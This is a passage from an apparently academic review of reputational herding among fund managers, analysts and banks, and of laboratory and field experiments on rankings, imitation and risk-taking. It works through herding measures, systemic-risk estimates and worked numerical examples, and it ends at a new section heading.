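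Researchers have confirmed the publicity effect more consistently than the effect of age. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1982 to 2002. Forecasters at firms bearing their own names were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average interest-rate forecast than others. But forecasters who had taken part for ten years were about 0.04 points closer to the average than newcomers, the reverse of Lamont's result. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) also contradicts Lamont on experience, and suggests that a difference in how the two surveys work could explain both results.

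### Whether a good reputation leads to conformity

Evidence from investment newsletters seems at first to contradict the evidence on fund managers and analysts. *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (Graham, 1999) studied whether newsletters copied the recommendations of Value Line, a well-known investment advisory firm. A newsletter's analyst was more likely to copy if her reputation was high, if her ability was low, or if different analysts' private information tended to agree. Scharfstein and Stein originally thought their result required this last condition.

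However, experience is a poor stand-in for reputation. Managers who have survived twenty years are probably more able than average and know more about their own ability, which should make them bolder. They also have a better reputation to protect, which may make them more cautious. A study that measures only age or experience combines these effects, whereas Graham separates reputation from ability.

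Much of the conflict disappears once ability and reputation are separated. In Clement and Tse's study, accurate analysts were bolder, as Graham's result on ability would suggest. In Chevalier and Ellison's study, managers of large funds were more conventional, which is consistent with Graham's result on reputation if the best-regarded managers run the largest funds. The table compares the main findings with the models described earlier.

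| Finding | Models that fit | Models that do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Younger fund managers and inexperienced analysts conform more | Avery and Chevalier's example, if people learn about their own ability with experience | Prendergast and Stole |
| Newsletter analysts with high reputations copy more | Yoon's account of reputation, Rajan on established managers | Models in which a good reputation makes people independent |
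| Less able newsletter analysts copy more | Avery and Chevalier's example | Zwiebel, in which the weakest managers innovate |
| Forecasters with firms in their own names stand apart | Effinger and Polborn, or Yoon if being right alone pays well | Scharfstein and Stein |

Some of these matches are loose. For example, Zwiebel's model depends on the threat of dismissal, which a newsletter writer with her own business does not face. What a person could lose, and who decides whether they lose it, may matter more than age or reputation alone.

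### Rare losses in the dismissal figures

These studies measure boldness in ordinary forecasts and ordinary portfolio risk, but none measures exposure to a rare disaster. Chevalier and Ellison estimated each fund's risk from monthly returns over a single year. In 49 years out of 50, the crash strategy described earlier would add a point to a fund's alpha without raising its measured risk, so young managers who took little measured risk could still have held such a strategy.

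The estimates suggest which managers the strategy would tempt. Suppose a young manager is slightly behind the market and has a 25 per cent chance of losing his post this year. An extra percentage point of return lowers that chance to 23.3 per cent. Even if he would certainly lose his post in a crash, his overall risk with the strategy is 24.8 per cent, almost the same as without it. If companies kept half of the managers who crashed together, his risk would fall to 23.8 per cent.

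A young manager who is ahead of the market, with a 10 per cent chance of losing his post, gains much less from an extra point. The strategy would raise his overall risk to 11.5 per cent, or to 10.5 per cent if companies kept half of the managers whose funds crashed. The incentive to use the strategy is therefore strongest for young managers who are behind. This partly agrees with Rajan's expectation that unproven managers would take the most hidden tail risk. The share of managers kept after a crash is an assumption, because there was no crash in 1992–1994 from which to estimate it.

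## Evidence from fund portfolios, bank lending and market prices

If managers copy one another to protect their careers, their investments should be more alike than they would be by chance. Economists can check this for funds because many report their holdings every quarter or month. Economists know less about what individual banks hold, but banks' loan losses and share prices are more direct evidence of whether institutions would fail together.

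### Counting buyers and sellers

Many studies of herding among funds use a measure from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*. For each company's shares in each quarter, they count the managers who bought and the managers who sold, and calculate

*H = |B/(B + S) − p| − A*.

*B* is the number of buyers and *S* the number of sellers. *p* is the proportion of purchases among all the managers' trades that quarter, which accounts for quarters when managers buy most shares because savers are sending them money. *A* is the average gap between *B/(B + S)* and *p* that chance alone would produce.

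Suppose half of all trades in a quarter are purchases and ten managers trade a particular share. If each manager decided whether to buy or sell by tossing a coin, the proportion of buyers would still differ from half by an average of 12.3 percentage points. If seven buy and three sell, the gap is 20 points, so *H* is 7.7 per cent. If five buy and five sell, the gap is zero, so *H* is minus 12.3 per cent.

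Lakonishok and colleagues applied the measure to 341 managers who ran 769 American pension funds between 1985 and 1989. These managers competed for the same clients and were evaluated by the same service, so they had more reason to herd than a random group of investors. Yet *H* averaged only 2.7 per cent, with a median of 0.1 per cent. If purchases and sales were equal in number across the market, this average would mean that 52.7 per cent of the managers trading a typical share traded in one direction and 47.3 per cent in the other. Other managers' trades explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in whether a given manager bought or sold.

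The average herding measure was 6.1 per cent for the smallest companies and 1.6 per cent for the largest, which accounted for most of the money. One possible explanation is that managers have less public information about small companies, so they can learn more from one another's trades. Another is that they find it embarrassing to keep a small, unknown share that everyone else is selling, but not to keep IBM.

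Wermers, in *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices* (1999), found an average herding level of 3.4 per cent among American mutual funds from 1975 to 1994. Aggressive-growth funds herded about twice as much as growth-and-income funds.

These averages probably understate how far managers lean the same way. Suppose each of ten managers has a 60 per cent chance of buying one share and a 40 per cent chance of buying another. They lean by 10 points in each case, but *H* averages only 2.4 per cent, because random variation partly hides the lean and the formula still subtracts the full gap that chance would produce if there were no lean. With 20 managers, *H* averages 3.3 per cent, and with 100 it averages 6.1 per cent. Lakonishok and colleagues found similarly little herding in shares that at least 20 managers traded, so the true lean may have been two or three times the figure they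 reported, though managers would still have disagreed about most shares.

A more serious limitation is that all these pension funds invested only in shares. If every manager had moved clients' money from bonds into shares in the same quarter, the data would not have shown it. Such a move would expose savers to a shared loss far more than a common preference for one company over another would.

### Following last quarter's trades

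The measure *H* also ignores the order in which managers trade, although a manager who copies has to act after someone else. In *Institutional Herding*, Sias (2004) therefore measured the correlation between the proportion of buyers among the institutions trading each share in one quarter and the same proportion in the quarter before. This correlation is positive if institutions follow one another, but also if a large fund spreads one purchase over several months. Sias separated the two effects by splitting the correlation into a part from pairs of trades by the same institution and a part from pairs by different institutions.

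Bonetti (2021), in *Pension Fund Equity Performance*, used this method on monthly data for Dutch pension funds from 2009 to 2018. For shares that at least three funds traded, the correlation between one month's demand and the next month's was 0.197, which means that one month's demand accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the next month's. Just over half of the correlation came from funds following each other, and the rest came from funds continuing their own trades.

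The amount of herding researchers report depends heavily on the measure they use. In *Do Mutual Funds Herd in Industries?*, Celiker, Chowdhury and Sonaer (2015) applied both measures to the same American mutual funds over 1980–2013, treating each industry as a single share. *H* averaged about 1.6 per cent, which they considered low. The correlation between quarters was between 0.23 and 0.29, depending on how many funds had to be trading an industry for it to be included, and most of that correlation came from funds following other funds.

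The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on how persistent funds' preferences among industries are, not on how strong they are. Suppose 52 per cent of funds buy into each of half the industries and 48 per cent buy into each of the rest, and every industry's percentage stays the same the next quarter. With a very large number of funds, *H* is only 2 per cent while the correlation is 1. Funds' preferences among industries therefore seem weak but long-lasting.

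Some of this persistence comes from savers. When money flows into a fund for several quarters, the manager may keep buying what the fund already owns. Celiker and colleagues allowed for this by counting a fund as a buyer only if the industry also became a larger part of its portfolio. The correlation then fell to between 0.13 and 0.16, but *H* rose to more than 3.6 per cent.

None of these figures shows why managers trade alike. Sias thought that institutions mostly followed each other because they inferred information from each other's trades, as in a cascade. Wermers adds that they may analyse the same indicators or dislike the same kinds of shares, such as those that are hard to sell. Any of these would produce much the same trades as managers protecting their reputations.

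### Whether the followers do worse

In a cascade, people copy because it improves their own decisions, whereas reputational herding can make investors worse off. One way to look for the difference is to compare funds that follow the crowd with funds that don't. *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?* (Jiang and Verardo, 2018) makes this comparison for 2,255 American mutual funds between 1990 and 2009.

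One study estimated how strongly each fund's trades in a quarter resembled those of all large institutions in the previous quarter. It controlled for each company's size, recent share-price performance and book-to-market ratio, because funds with similar styles might choose similar shares without copying. The average fund hardly followed other institutions. When institutions' demand for a share was one standard deviation above normal, the fund's demand rose by about 0.02 standard deviations the next quarter. Among the tenth of funds that followed most, the rise was 0.15 standard deviations. The tenth that followed least tended to trade in the opposite direction.

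The funds that followed the crowd most closely earned 2.28 percentage points a year less than those that most often went against it. The gap narrowed but remained two years later. Funds that went against the crowd also chose better among shares that institutions barely traded, and their purchases predicted what other institutions would buy next. Jiang and Verardo conclude that these funds had more skilful managers.

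That conclusion makes it harder to measure how much copying hurts performance. If unskilled managers copy because they know little, they may do worse than skilled managers but better than they would by relying on their own judgement. The gap of 2.28 points combines any harm from copying with a difference in ability. Measuring the harm alone would require knowing how the followers would have invested if they couldn't see what others did.

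Bonetti found a gap of 1.32 points a year between Dutch pension funds that followed others and those that didn't, but the estimate is imprecise because his data covered only 62 institutions. The same funds tended to follow year after year. Smaller funds were more likely to follow, which Bonetti thinks could be either because they do limited research or because the firms managing their money want to avoid blame and keep them as clients.

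Jiang and Verardo's figures on careers fit the reputational account more closely. They estimate that a manager who strongly followed the crowd had a 4.2 per cent chance of losing his post and disappearing from the data by the next quarter, compared with 5.5 per cent for a manager with the same past performance who went against it. For inexperienced managers the figures were 5.1 and 7.4 per cent. For experienced ones they were 4.0 and 4.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced managers also followed the crowd more, as Chevalier and Ellison found with a different measure and an earlier sample.

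A young manager could therefore belong to a group with worse returns and still be safer in his job. But the managers who went against the crowd were more skilful on average, so some who disappeared from the data may have left for better-paid work at hedge funds or to run their own firms. If so, the 1.3-point difference in job losses overstates the penalty for going against the crowd.

### Prices after a herd has passed

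Share prices offer another test of why funds buy the same shares. If many funds buy a share because they have learned something true about the company, the price should rise and stay up. If they are copying each other for reasons unrelated to the company, the price should rise and later fall back.

Wermers found that shares mutual funds had bought in herds outperformed those they had sold in herds by about 4 percentage points over the next six months. The price changes appeared to be permanent. He took this as evidence for the theories that funds act on information and against the theory that they protect their reputations. Celiker and colleagues likewise found no later price reversal in the industries funds had herded into.

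Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo (2010), in *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding*, show that reputational herding can produce the same pattern for a while. In their model, fund managers trade one after another with dealers who can set their own prices. Suppose half the managers are good and always receive the right signal about an asset that will pay either 1 or 0, while the other half receive signals no better than a coin flip. Earlier purchases have raised the chance that the asset will pay 1 to 75 per cent. A manager who then receives a favourable signal puts the chance at 90 per cent, so the asset is worth 0.90 to him as an investment.

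The manager also wants investors to think he is good. If he buys, he can expect them eventually to put the probability that he is good at 0.60. If he doesn't trade, they will usually assume that his signal was unfavourable, and he can expect a probability of only 0.07. Suppose it is worth 0.1 to him for investors to be certain that he is good. He will then pay up to 0.95 for the asset, and the dealer charges him that much. After he buys, the next manager with a favourable signal will pay 1.03, even though the asset can pay at most 1.

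As in the Scharfstein and Stein model, a manager with an unfavourable signal is reluctant to contradict his colleagues, so he doesn't sell. If fund managers make up enough of the market, the price tends to keep rising in the short term and falls back only when the asset's true value becomes known. Dasgupta and colleagues cite several studies that find such reversals over long periods, including one of their own. Wermers's case against reputational herding depends on the price changes being permanent, so these studies weaken it. But a late reversal doesn't prove that managers were worried about their reputations, since investors who overreact to good news would also push prices too high.

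### Knowing that prices are too high

In the late 1990s, technology shares rose to prices that many professionals considered absurd. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) reports that hedge funds invested heavily in them anyway, gained from the rise, and avoided much of the fall by cutting their holdings of shares that were about to drop. The managers were well aware of the overpricing, according to an account of the study by Stanford GSB (2005), the business school where Nagel taught.

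The hedge funds' behaviour therefore fits only part of the chain of claims. They bought what everyone else was buying although they thought it overpriced, but they made money from it and did not share fully in the losses. Fear of blame isn't needed to explain this, since someone investing only their own money would also buy an overpriced asset if they expected to sell it in time. Most investors can't do this together, because each needs someone to sell to.

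Managers with worse timing may join a bubble because they fear falling behind. Sato (2016), in *Fund Tournaments and Asset Bubbles*, models managers who discover one after another that an asset is overpriced. None of them knows how many others have noticed, and the price collapses once enough of them have sold. Savers then withdraw money according to rank, leaving each manager a fraction *e^(−θr)* of the fund, where *r* runs from 0 (top) to 1 (bottom) and *θ* measures how much savers care about rankings.

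Comparison with rivals doesn't always prolong the bubble in this model. Suppose a manager who sells now keeps a fund worth 1 and finishes in the middle of the ranking. If he waits, he has a 20 per cent chance of finishing top with a fund worth 1.9 and an 80 per cent chance of being caught in the crash and finishing last with a fund worth 0.8. The table shows how much money he can expect to manage afterwards.

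| How much savers care about rank | Sell now | Wait | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all (*θ* = 0) | 1.00 | 1.02 | Wait |
| Moderately (*θ* = 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.77 | Sell |
| A great deal (*θ* = 2) | 0.37 | 0.47 | Wait |

A manager moderately concerned about rank worries mainly about finishing last, so he sells. When savers abandon everyone except the leaders, finishing in the middle is worth little, so he gambles on finishing first. Sato cites evidence on both sides. One study found that young managers bought more of the overpriced technology shares than older managers did, while another found that funds whose contracts rewarded performance more strongly bought fewer of them.

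### Funds that are ahead or behind at mid-year

Investors pay most attention to how funds rank over a calendar year, and new money goes mainly to those at the top. In 1996 Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks argued that a manager who is trailing at the end of June should take more risk for the rest of the year, since he gains a lot by reaching the top and loses little by falling further behind. They found that trailing funds raised their risk compared with leading ones. Jeffrey Busse, in a 2001 study, found no such increase.

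Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, think earlier researchers gave too little attention to the leaders. In their model only the winner gets a prize, and all the managers who are behind take as much risk as they can. The leader should do the same if her lead is small, but stop taking risk if it is large. When she is barely ahead of two rivals, she has a one-in-four chance of winning if she stops, because both rivals must have below-average luck, and a one-in-three chance if she gambles as they do. With a lead equal to one standard deviation of a rival's remaining return, she wins 71 per cent of the time by stopping and 63 per cent by gambling.

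Chen and colleagues tested this on daily returns from 1999 to 2022. Compared with funds in the middle, leading funds reduced their volatility in the second half of the year by 0.42 percentage points, and those with the biggest leads reduced it most. Trailing funds also reduced theirs, by 0.34 points. This contradicts the claim that trailing managers gamble, and Chen and colleagues' own model doesn't explain it. They suggest that trailing managers may fear dismissal. Chevalier and Ellison's figures for young managers would support this, because falling further behind raised their risk of dismissal more than catching up lowered it.

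Leaders cut risk slightly more than trailing funds, so a researcher who only compared the two groups would conclude that trailing funds took more risk. This may explain part of the disagreement. A trailing manager's switch to the crash strategy described earlier would also not show up in measured volatility.

### Banks that admit their losses together

When a borrower can't repay, a bank can write off the loan or postpone the loss by lending the borrower more. In *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, Rajan (1994) argued that managers who care about their short-term reputations choose between the two partly by watching other banks.

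Suppose half of bank managers are able. In a normal year, 10 per cent of able managers and 40 per cent of the others have serious loan losses. In a regional slump, the figures are 70 and 80 per cent. If a manager admits losses when investors think the year is normal, they lower their estimate of the probability that he is able from 0.5 to 0.2. If they know there is a slump, they lower it only to 0.47. A manager therefore has good reason to hide his losses until investors believe the whole region is in trouble, and other banks' announcements help to convince them.

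In Rajan's account, banks lend too freely for too long, and then write off loans and restrict lending at about the same time as one another. Their individual decisions can turn a gradual decline among borrowers into a sudden shortage of credit. He found support for the theory in the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s.

This is one of the few studies in which bankers benefit from failing together, as Keynes described in 1931. However, New England's banks had lent heavily against property in the region, and prices there had fallen, so many would have had to write off loans in the same few years even if none had watched the others. Rajan's theory is also mainly about when bankers admit losses. It gives them a weaker reason to make the same bad loans, although a banker who expects others to admit losses when he does has less to fear from making the loan.

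### Measuring a bank's part in a wider crisis

Economists who study joint failure often use a measure called ΔCoVaR, which Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier developed. It builds on value at risk, the loss that a firm or a market exceeds only rarely. A bank's weekly value at risk at the 95 per cent level, for example, is the loss it exceeds in one week out of twenty. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in a given condition. The measure compares two such conditions:

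*ΔCoVaR = (CoVaR when the bank is at its own value at risk) − (CoVaR when the bank has a median week)*.

Suppose the system's value at risk is 4 per cent when a bank has a median week and 7 per cent when it has one of its worst. The bank's ΔCoVaR is then 3 percentage points. Economists usually call this the bank's contribution to systemic risk, but it doesn't show that the bank caused the increase. The bank may have had a bad week because the rest of the system did.

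ΔCoVaR can also rise because a bank's returns become more correlated with the system's, without any special tendency for the two to share extreme losses. If returns are normally distributed, ΔCoVaR at the 95 per cent level is *1.645ρσ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the bank's returns and the system's, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the system's returns. With *σ* at 3 per cent, raising *ρ* from 0.5 to 0.68 raises ΔCoVaR from 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

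Researchers usually calculate this measure from share prices, so, like Goodhart and Wagner's proposed capital charge, it would miss a danger that investors haven't noticed.

### Banks whose chief executives have more to gain

*Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk* (Nguyen, Suardi and Zhao, 2025) uses ΔCoVaR to study American financial firms from 1992 to 2021. It compares each chief executive's pay with that of the second-highest-paid chief executive in the same industry and size group. A wider gap means that a chief executive could gain more by rising to the top of the industry. When the gap was one standard deviation wider, the firm's ΔCoVaR was higher by 36 per cent of its mean at the 95 per cent level and by 49 per cent at the 99 per cent level.

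These are large effects. If returns followed a normal distribution, the proportional increase would be the same at both levels, so the larger figure for the worst weeks suggests more than ordinary co-movement, although the difference could be within the margin of error. Even at the 99 per cent level, the measure concerns losses that occur in one period out of a hundred, or about once every two years with weekly data.

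Nguyen and colleagues identify two ways the pay gap might raise systemic risk. First, firms with wider gaps were riskier on their own, with share prices that were more volatile and more likely to fall suddenly. Second, their share prices moved more closely with the rest of the industry's, they earned more from activities other than lending, and they held less capital. Nguyen and colleagues attribute 30 to 50 per cent of the total effect to this second group of differences, which they call correlated activities.

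That share may exaggerate how much the firms resembled one another. A bank with little capital is in more danger whatever its rivals do, so low capital is not in itself a correlated activity. The usual calculation of ΔCoVaR also multiplies a bank's own risk by a fixed estimate of how sensitive the system is to that bank, so ΔCoVaR rises when a bank becomes more volatile, even if it hasn't become any more like other banks.

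A pay gap acts as the prize in a tournament, which is a different incentive from the fear of standing out. A chief executive who wants a better-paid job has to do better than rivals, and taking a risk they all share won't help. A wide gap should therefore encourage risks that other banks avoid, so the finding that it goes with shared risks is surprising. Perhaps ambitious chief executives all moved into the same few businesses because those promised the highest returns, rather than because they wanted to be like the rest.

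The size of the pay gap doesn't measure fear of standing out, which depends on what happens to a chief executive who falls behind alone. Two chief executives could face the same pay gap while one has a secure job and the other faces dismissal after a single bad year. A more direct test would be whether banks took on more shared risk where chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs for trailing their rivals. Researchers would also need to separate this motive from peer-based pay and the hope of a joint rescue, since both can raise shared risk.

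### Bankers who lost their own money

Evidence from the 2008 financial crisis counts against the idea that bankers knowingly took risks at other people's expense. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compares what chief executives had at stake before the crisis with how their banks did during it. Banks whose chief executives received more of their pay in options or cash bonuses did no worse than others. There was some evidence that banks did worse when their chief executives' interests were more closely tied to those of shareholders.

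On average, the chief executives' shares and options in their own banks had been worth more than eight times their annual pay. They did not sell in anticipation of the crisis, and they suffered very large losses. If they had expected a disaster, they would presumably have sold some shares, although a chief executive who sells heavily may alarm investors.

These losses are better evidence against reckless gambling than against conformity. If a bank's shares followed the crash strategy, a chief executive with eight years' pay in shares would lose an average of 1.8 per cent of a year's pay each year. Suppose keeping the job were worth five years' pay to him. He would still join in if abstaining raised his annual chance of dismissal by more than 0.35 percentage points. A large shareholding alone wouldn't deter him, though a strong dislike of risk might.

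In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used bankers' purchases and sales of their own homes to infer what they believed. They compared middle managers who worked on turning mortgages and other loans into securities with lawyers and with analysts who covered companies outside the housing business. If the managers had known in 2004–2006 that house prices were about to collapse, they could have sold their homes, moved somewhere smaller or at least put off buying a second house. On average they did none of these, and some groups bought particularly aggressively.

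These managers made much the same bet with their own money as they did at work, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation in which bankers recognised the danger and joined in to protect their careers. They were more like Keynes's bankers, who didn't see the danger coming, than the hedge fund managers who bought technology shares they thought were overpriced.

But career concerns could still have contributed to their ignorance. In Yoon's model, a follower who expects to imitate the leader may decide that information isn't worth acquiring. A banker who would have approved the same mortgages whatever he discovered had little reason to study house prices closely, and might have been just as uninformed when he bought a house himself. House purchases can therefore help show whether a banker knew, but not why he never found out.

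They also concern middle managers, while more senior people decided how much mortgage risk each bank would hold. A chief executive who sold his own houses in 2006 while his bank went on buying mortgages would fit the reputational theory much better, but the chief executives Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied kept their bank shares.

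## Evidence from experiments on rankings, reputation and imitation

Researchers can only guess at a banker's motives from records of trades and house purchases. In an experiment, they can control what each participant knows, who sees the participant's choices and how much the participant earns, which makes it easier to tell the effect of a reward from a coincidence.

### A laboratory job market

Few researchers have tested reputational herding in a laboratory. In *Gregarious Analysts*, Bizer and Spiwoks designed a test with market forecasts in which they set the rewards for following the herd or risking an individual forecast. In *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, Roider and Voskort (2016) let other participants set the rewards, so their experiment also tests whether employers give people a reason to copy. Roider and Voskort knew of no earlier laboratory test of reputational herding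 in a financial market.

The 90 participants were students in Heidelberg. Three investors take turns buying one of two assets, A or B. One asset will be worth 10 points and the other nothing, with equal odds for each. Half of investors are good and receive a signal that is right 90 per cent of the time, while the others receive a signal no better than a coin flip. Investors don't know their own type. As in the model by Dasgupta and colleagues, prices reflect the information in earlier purchases.

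The key case is a third investor whose predecessors both bought A but whose own signal favours B. By then A costs 9.3 points and B costs 3.0. A still has a 70 per cent chance of being the valuable asset, so it is worth 7 points on average. On average, then, copying loses 2.3 points and buying B breaks even, so an investor who cares only about trading profits should buy B.

All the students first played this version, then 60 played again as investors and the other 30 became employers. Six employers bid for each investor after seeing all the choices and results. The highest bidder paid the bid and received 20 points if the investor was good. In theory, an investor who follows her own signal earns a wage of 12.9 points if she is right and 3.3 if she is wrong. One who copies two predecessors earns 10 either way, because her choice reveals nothing about her. In the situation above, buying B brings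 the third investor an expected wage of 6.2. Copying therefore gains her 3.8 points in wages and loses her 2.3 in trading, so she should copy.

The wages had no detectable effect. Each student faced this situation in two mirror-image forms, which gives 120 choices. The students copied in 47.5 per cent of these choices without wages and in 41.7 per cent with wages. Seven choices changed in the direction the theory predicts and 14 in the opposite direction.

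This result counts against the theory, but the test was weak. The advantage of copying was 1.5 points, or 30 euro cents. Everyone also played the version without wages first and could keep a copy of their answers, so habit may have hidden an effect. Roider and Voskort cite another experiment, by Koch, Morgenstern and Raab, in which concern for reputation did influence how hard people worked, as Holmström's model predicts.

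The early investors also sometimes ignored their own signals, which made two matching purchases weaker evidence than the theory assumes. Roider and Voskort calculate that a third investor who knew how the others behaved would have lost by copying them, even after counting wages. Contradicting a crowd does less damage to an investor's reputation if people already suspect that the crowd isn't thinking.

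The employers' bids are evidence on whether failing alone is worse than failing alongside others. The table gives their average bids, in points, for a third investor whose two predecessors had agreed.

| | Copied the others | Went against them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turned out right | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Turned out wrong | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Employers offered twice as much for an investor who failed with her predecessors as for one who failed alone, which fits Keynes's remark of 1931. His stronger remark of 1936 fits the results poorly, since a lone success earned about three times as much as a shared failure. With only 30 employers, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Copying also gave less protection than the theory predicts. Even among the winning bids, which were higher, an investor who copied received an average of 16.1 points if she was right and 10.1 if she was wrong.

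### Copying when nobody is judging

Nearly half the choices in the version without wages were copies, although no employer was watching and copying lost money on average. Roider and Voskort call this simple imitation. Some students may also have chosen the asset more likely to be valuable without thinking enough about its price. An information cascade doesn't explain the copying, because the price already reflected what the earlier purchases revealed.

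*Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues, 2014) found strong copying outside the laboratory, again in a setting without employers. The researchers worked with a brokerage in Brazil that knew which of its clients were friends or relatives. In early 2012, its brokers telephoned 150 such pairs and offered them a new one-year investment that they could not resell. The minimum investment was 2,000 reais, about half the median client's monthly income.

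People might copy a friend's investment because they think the friend knows something, or because they want to own what the friend owns. These reasons are hard to separate because a friend who decides to buy an asset normally ends up owning it. The brokerage separated them with a lottery. When the first member of a pair asked to buy, a computer approved the purchase with probability one half. The broker called the second member later the same day. The table shows the results for pairs whose first member had asked to buy.

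| What the second member heard | Asked to buy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the friend | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| The friend wanted the asset but lost the lottery | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| The friend wanted the asset and got it | 26 of 28 (93%) |

Learning that a friend wanted the asset raised demand by 29 percentage points, and learning that the friend would also own it raised demand by another 22. Similar tastes explain little of this. Among second members who heard nothing, about 39 per cent asked to buy when the friend had declined, almost the same share as when the friend had asked to buy. The groups are small, though, and if one of the 26 buyers in the last row had refused, the effect of ownership would not have been statistically significant at the usual level.

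In a later survey, clients said that their friend's choice had improved their opinion of the asset. The effect of learning was largest when the friend understood finance well and the client did not. Clients whose friends owned the asset also gave answers consistent with wanting to keep up with them. Buying the asset too keeps the client from falling behind if it does well. The chief executives in Albuquerque and colleagues' model invest like their rivals for a similar reason, but these clients had no contract or career to protect.

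The experiment shows only that people copy purchases. The brokerage didn't want to tell clients that a friend had turned the asset down, so nobody knows whether they would have copied a refusal as readily.

### What a ranking does to those who are behind

The clients in Brazil made choices more like their friends', but a ranking can make people's choices diverge. In the main experiment of *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018), 252 finance professionals divided money between a safe and a risky asset over eight rounds. The safe asset returned 1.5 per cent a round, and the risky one returned 3.6 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 percentage points. Participants started with 90 euros, could borrow to invest up to twice what they had, and had a one-in-five chance of receiving their final wealth in cash.

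The researchers assigned participants to one of three versions of the experiment. In the first, participants saw only their own results. In the second, after each round they also saw an anonymous table that ranked six participants by wealth but had no effect on pay. In the third, rank determined pay. The bottom three received nothing, and the top three divided the group's total wealth, with half going to the winner.

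Participants who were behind took significantly more risk when they could see the ranking. In an earlier draft with the same title, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) give figures for 204 professionals. Those in first place put 95 per cent of their wealth in the risky asset whether or not they saw the ranking. Those in the bottom three places put in 116 to 120 per cent if they saw it, about 30 percentage points more than those who were equally far behind but couldn't see it. Paying the professionals by rank made little further difference. Among 432 students, those who were behind took more risk only when rank determined pay.

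The effect on professionals as a whole is less certain. In the draft, showing the table raised the average share in the risky asset from 88 to 104 per cent. Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2021) used a larger sample in *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* and found averages of 97 and 104 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lindner and colleagues also tested whether people become more careful when they risk public embarrassment. In some sessions, participants knew from the start that the researchers would announce the best or the worst performer to everyone in the room. Students took more risk on average with either announcement, and professionals showed no clear change. However, participants could see only how much the others had, not how they had invested it, so they could not easily avoid last place by copying.

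In these experiments, people's ranks depended partly on their own earlier choices. *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2020) avoided this by giving 805 American professionals random starting ranks. Each professional chose between a certain gain of $2.25 and a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of winning $9 and a 25 per cent chance of losing $18. Both options are worth $2.25 on average, but only the lottery could improve someone's rank. Some professionals played for themselves and others for real clients who had put in their own money. The table shows the share of choices that favoured the lottery, calculated from the study's estimates.

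| | Top three ranks | Bottom three ranks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playing for themselves | 50% | 62% |
| Playing for a client, with the same payoff as the client | 50% | 60% |
| The same, with a reminder about the client | 56% | 64% |
| Playing for a client for a fixed fee, with the reminder | 61% | 60% |

Professionals who were behind gambled more, both with their own money and with their clients'. When they were paid a fixed fee, rank no longer made a visible difference, but the closest comparison, with the third row, is too imprecise to show that the fee was responsible. The gap closed largely because those at the top gambled more, while those at the bottom did not become much more careful. A regulator who replaced bonuses with salaries might therefore weaken the effect of rank without reducing risk.

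### Which rewards spread people out

The experiments suggest that people gamble when they are behind and have little to lose by falling further, and that they copy others when they want to avoid being left behind. A prize for the leaders encourages gambling, as does a ranking with no prize attached among professionals. A friend's ownership of an asset encourages copying. Employers who pay for apparent ability would be expected to encourage copying too, but they did not in Roider and Voskort's experiment.

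None of the ranking experiments included the threat of dismissal, which could explain why trailing professionals took more risk in the laboratory while the trailing funds that Chen and colleagues studied took less.

A ranking that leads investors to take different amounts of risk doesn't necessarily protect an industry from a shared loss. In the first ranking experiment, professionals could take more risk only by buying more of the same kind of asset. If that asset fell by 40 per cent in one round, a leader with 95 per cent of her wealth in it would lose 38 per cent. A trailing investor with 118 per cent in it would lose about 47 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent had he not known his rank. Their losses would differ more than without the ranking, but both would be large and happen at the same time. To reduce correlated tail exposure, investors have to differ in the kind of risk they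 take as well as the amount.

People who are ahead may find a tail risk more attractive than people who are behind. Kirchler and colleagues' draft describes an experiment by Dijk and co-authors in which students chose among assets that differed mainly in the shape of their risks. Those who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead mostly chose assets with returns that are usually good but occasionally very bad. This makes sense if rank is what matters, since one extra point a year can protect a narrow lead but won't close a wide gap. In the 2020 experiment, the lottery also had more frequent gains than losses, yet people who were behind chose it more often. However, their only alternative was a sum too small to improve their rank.

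### Mild losses and short careers

The stakes in these experiments were reasonable for an hour's work but tiny compared with those in a career. The professionals in the 2016 draft earned 54 euros on average for 45 minutes, nearly three times their usual hourly pay after tax. Roider and Voskort's students earned about 14 euros in two hours. The Brazilian clients risked much more, but part of their investment was a low-risk property note.

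The experiments also involved frequent, moderate losses, whereas tail risk involves rare, severe ones. The risky asset in the 2018 experiment lost money in about two rounds out of five, and the lottery in the 2020 experiment lost one time in four. A trailing professional with 118 per cent of his wealth in the risky asset would lose 60 per cent or more in about one round in 3,000, compared with one year in fifty under the crash strategy described earlier. People who accept frequent, moderate losses to improve their rank might refuse the crash strategy, or might accept it more readily because it rarely seems dangerous.

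A closer test would offer participants a strategy with a small chance of a crash, show them which of their peers had adopted it, and let employers decide whom to dismiss after it crashed. The researchers would have to tell participants the odds of a crash in advance, because 85 per cent of groups would not see one in eight rounds.

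## Evidence from crises and from those who refused to follow

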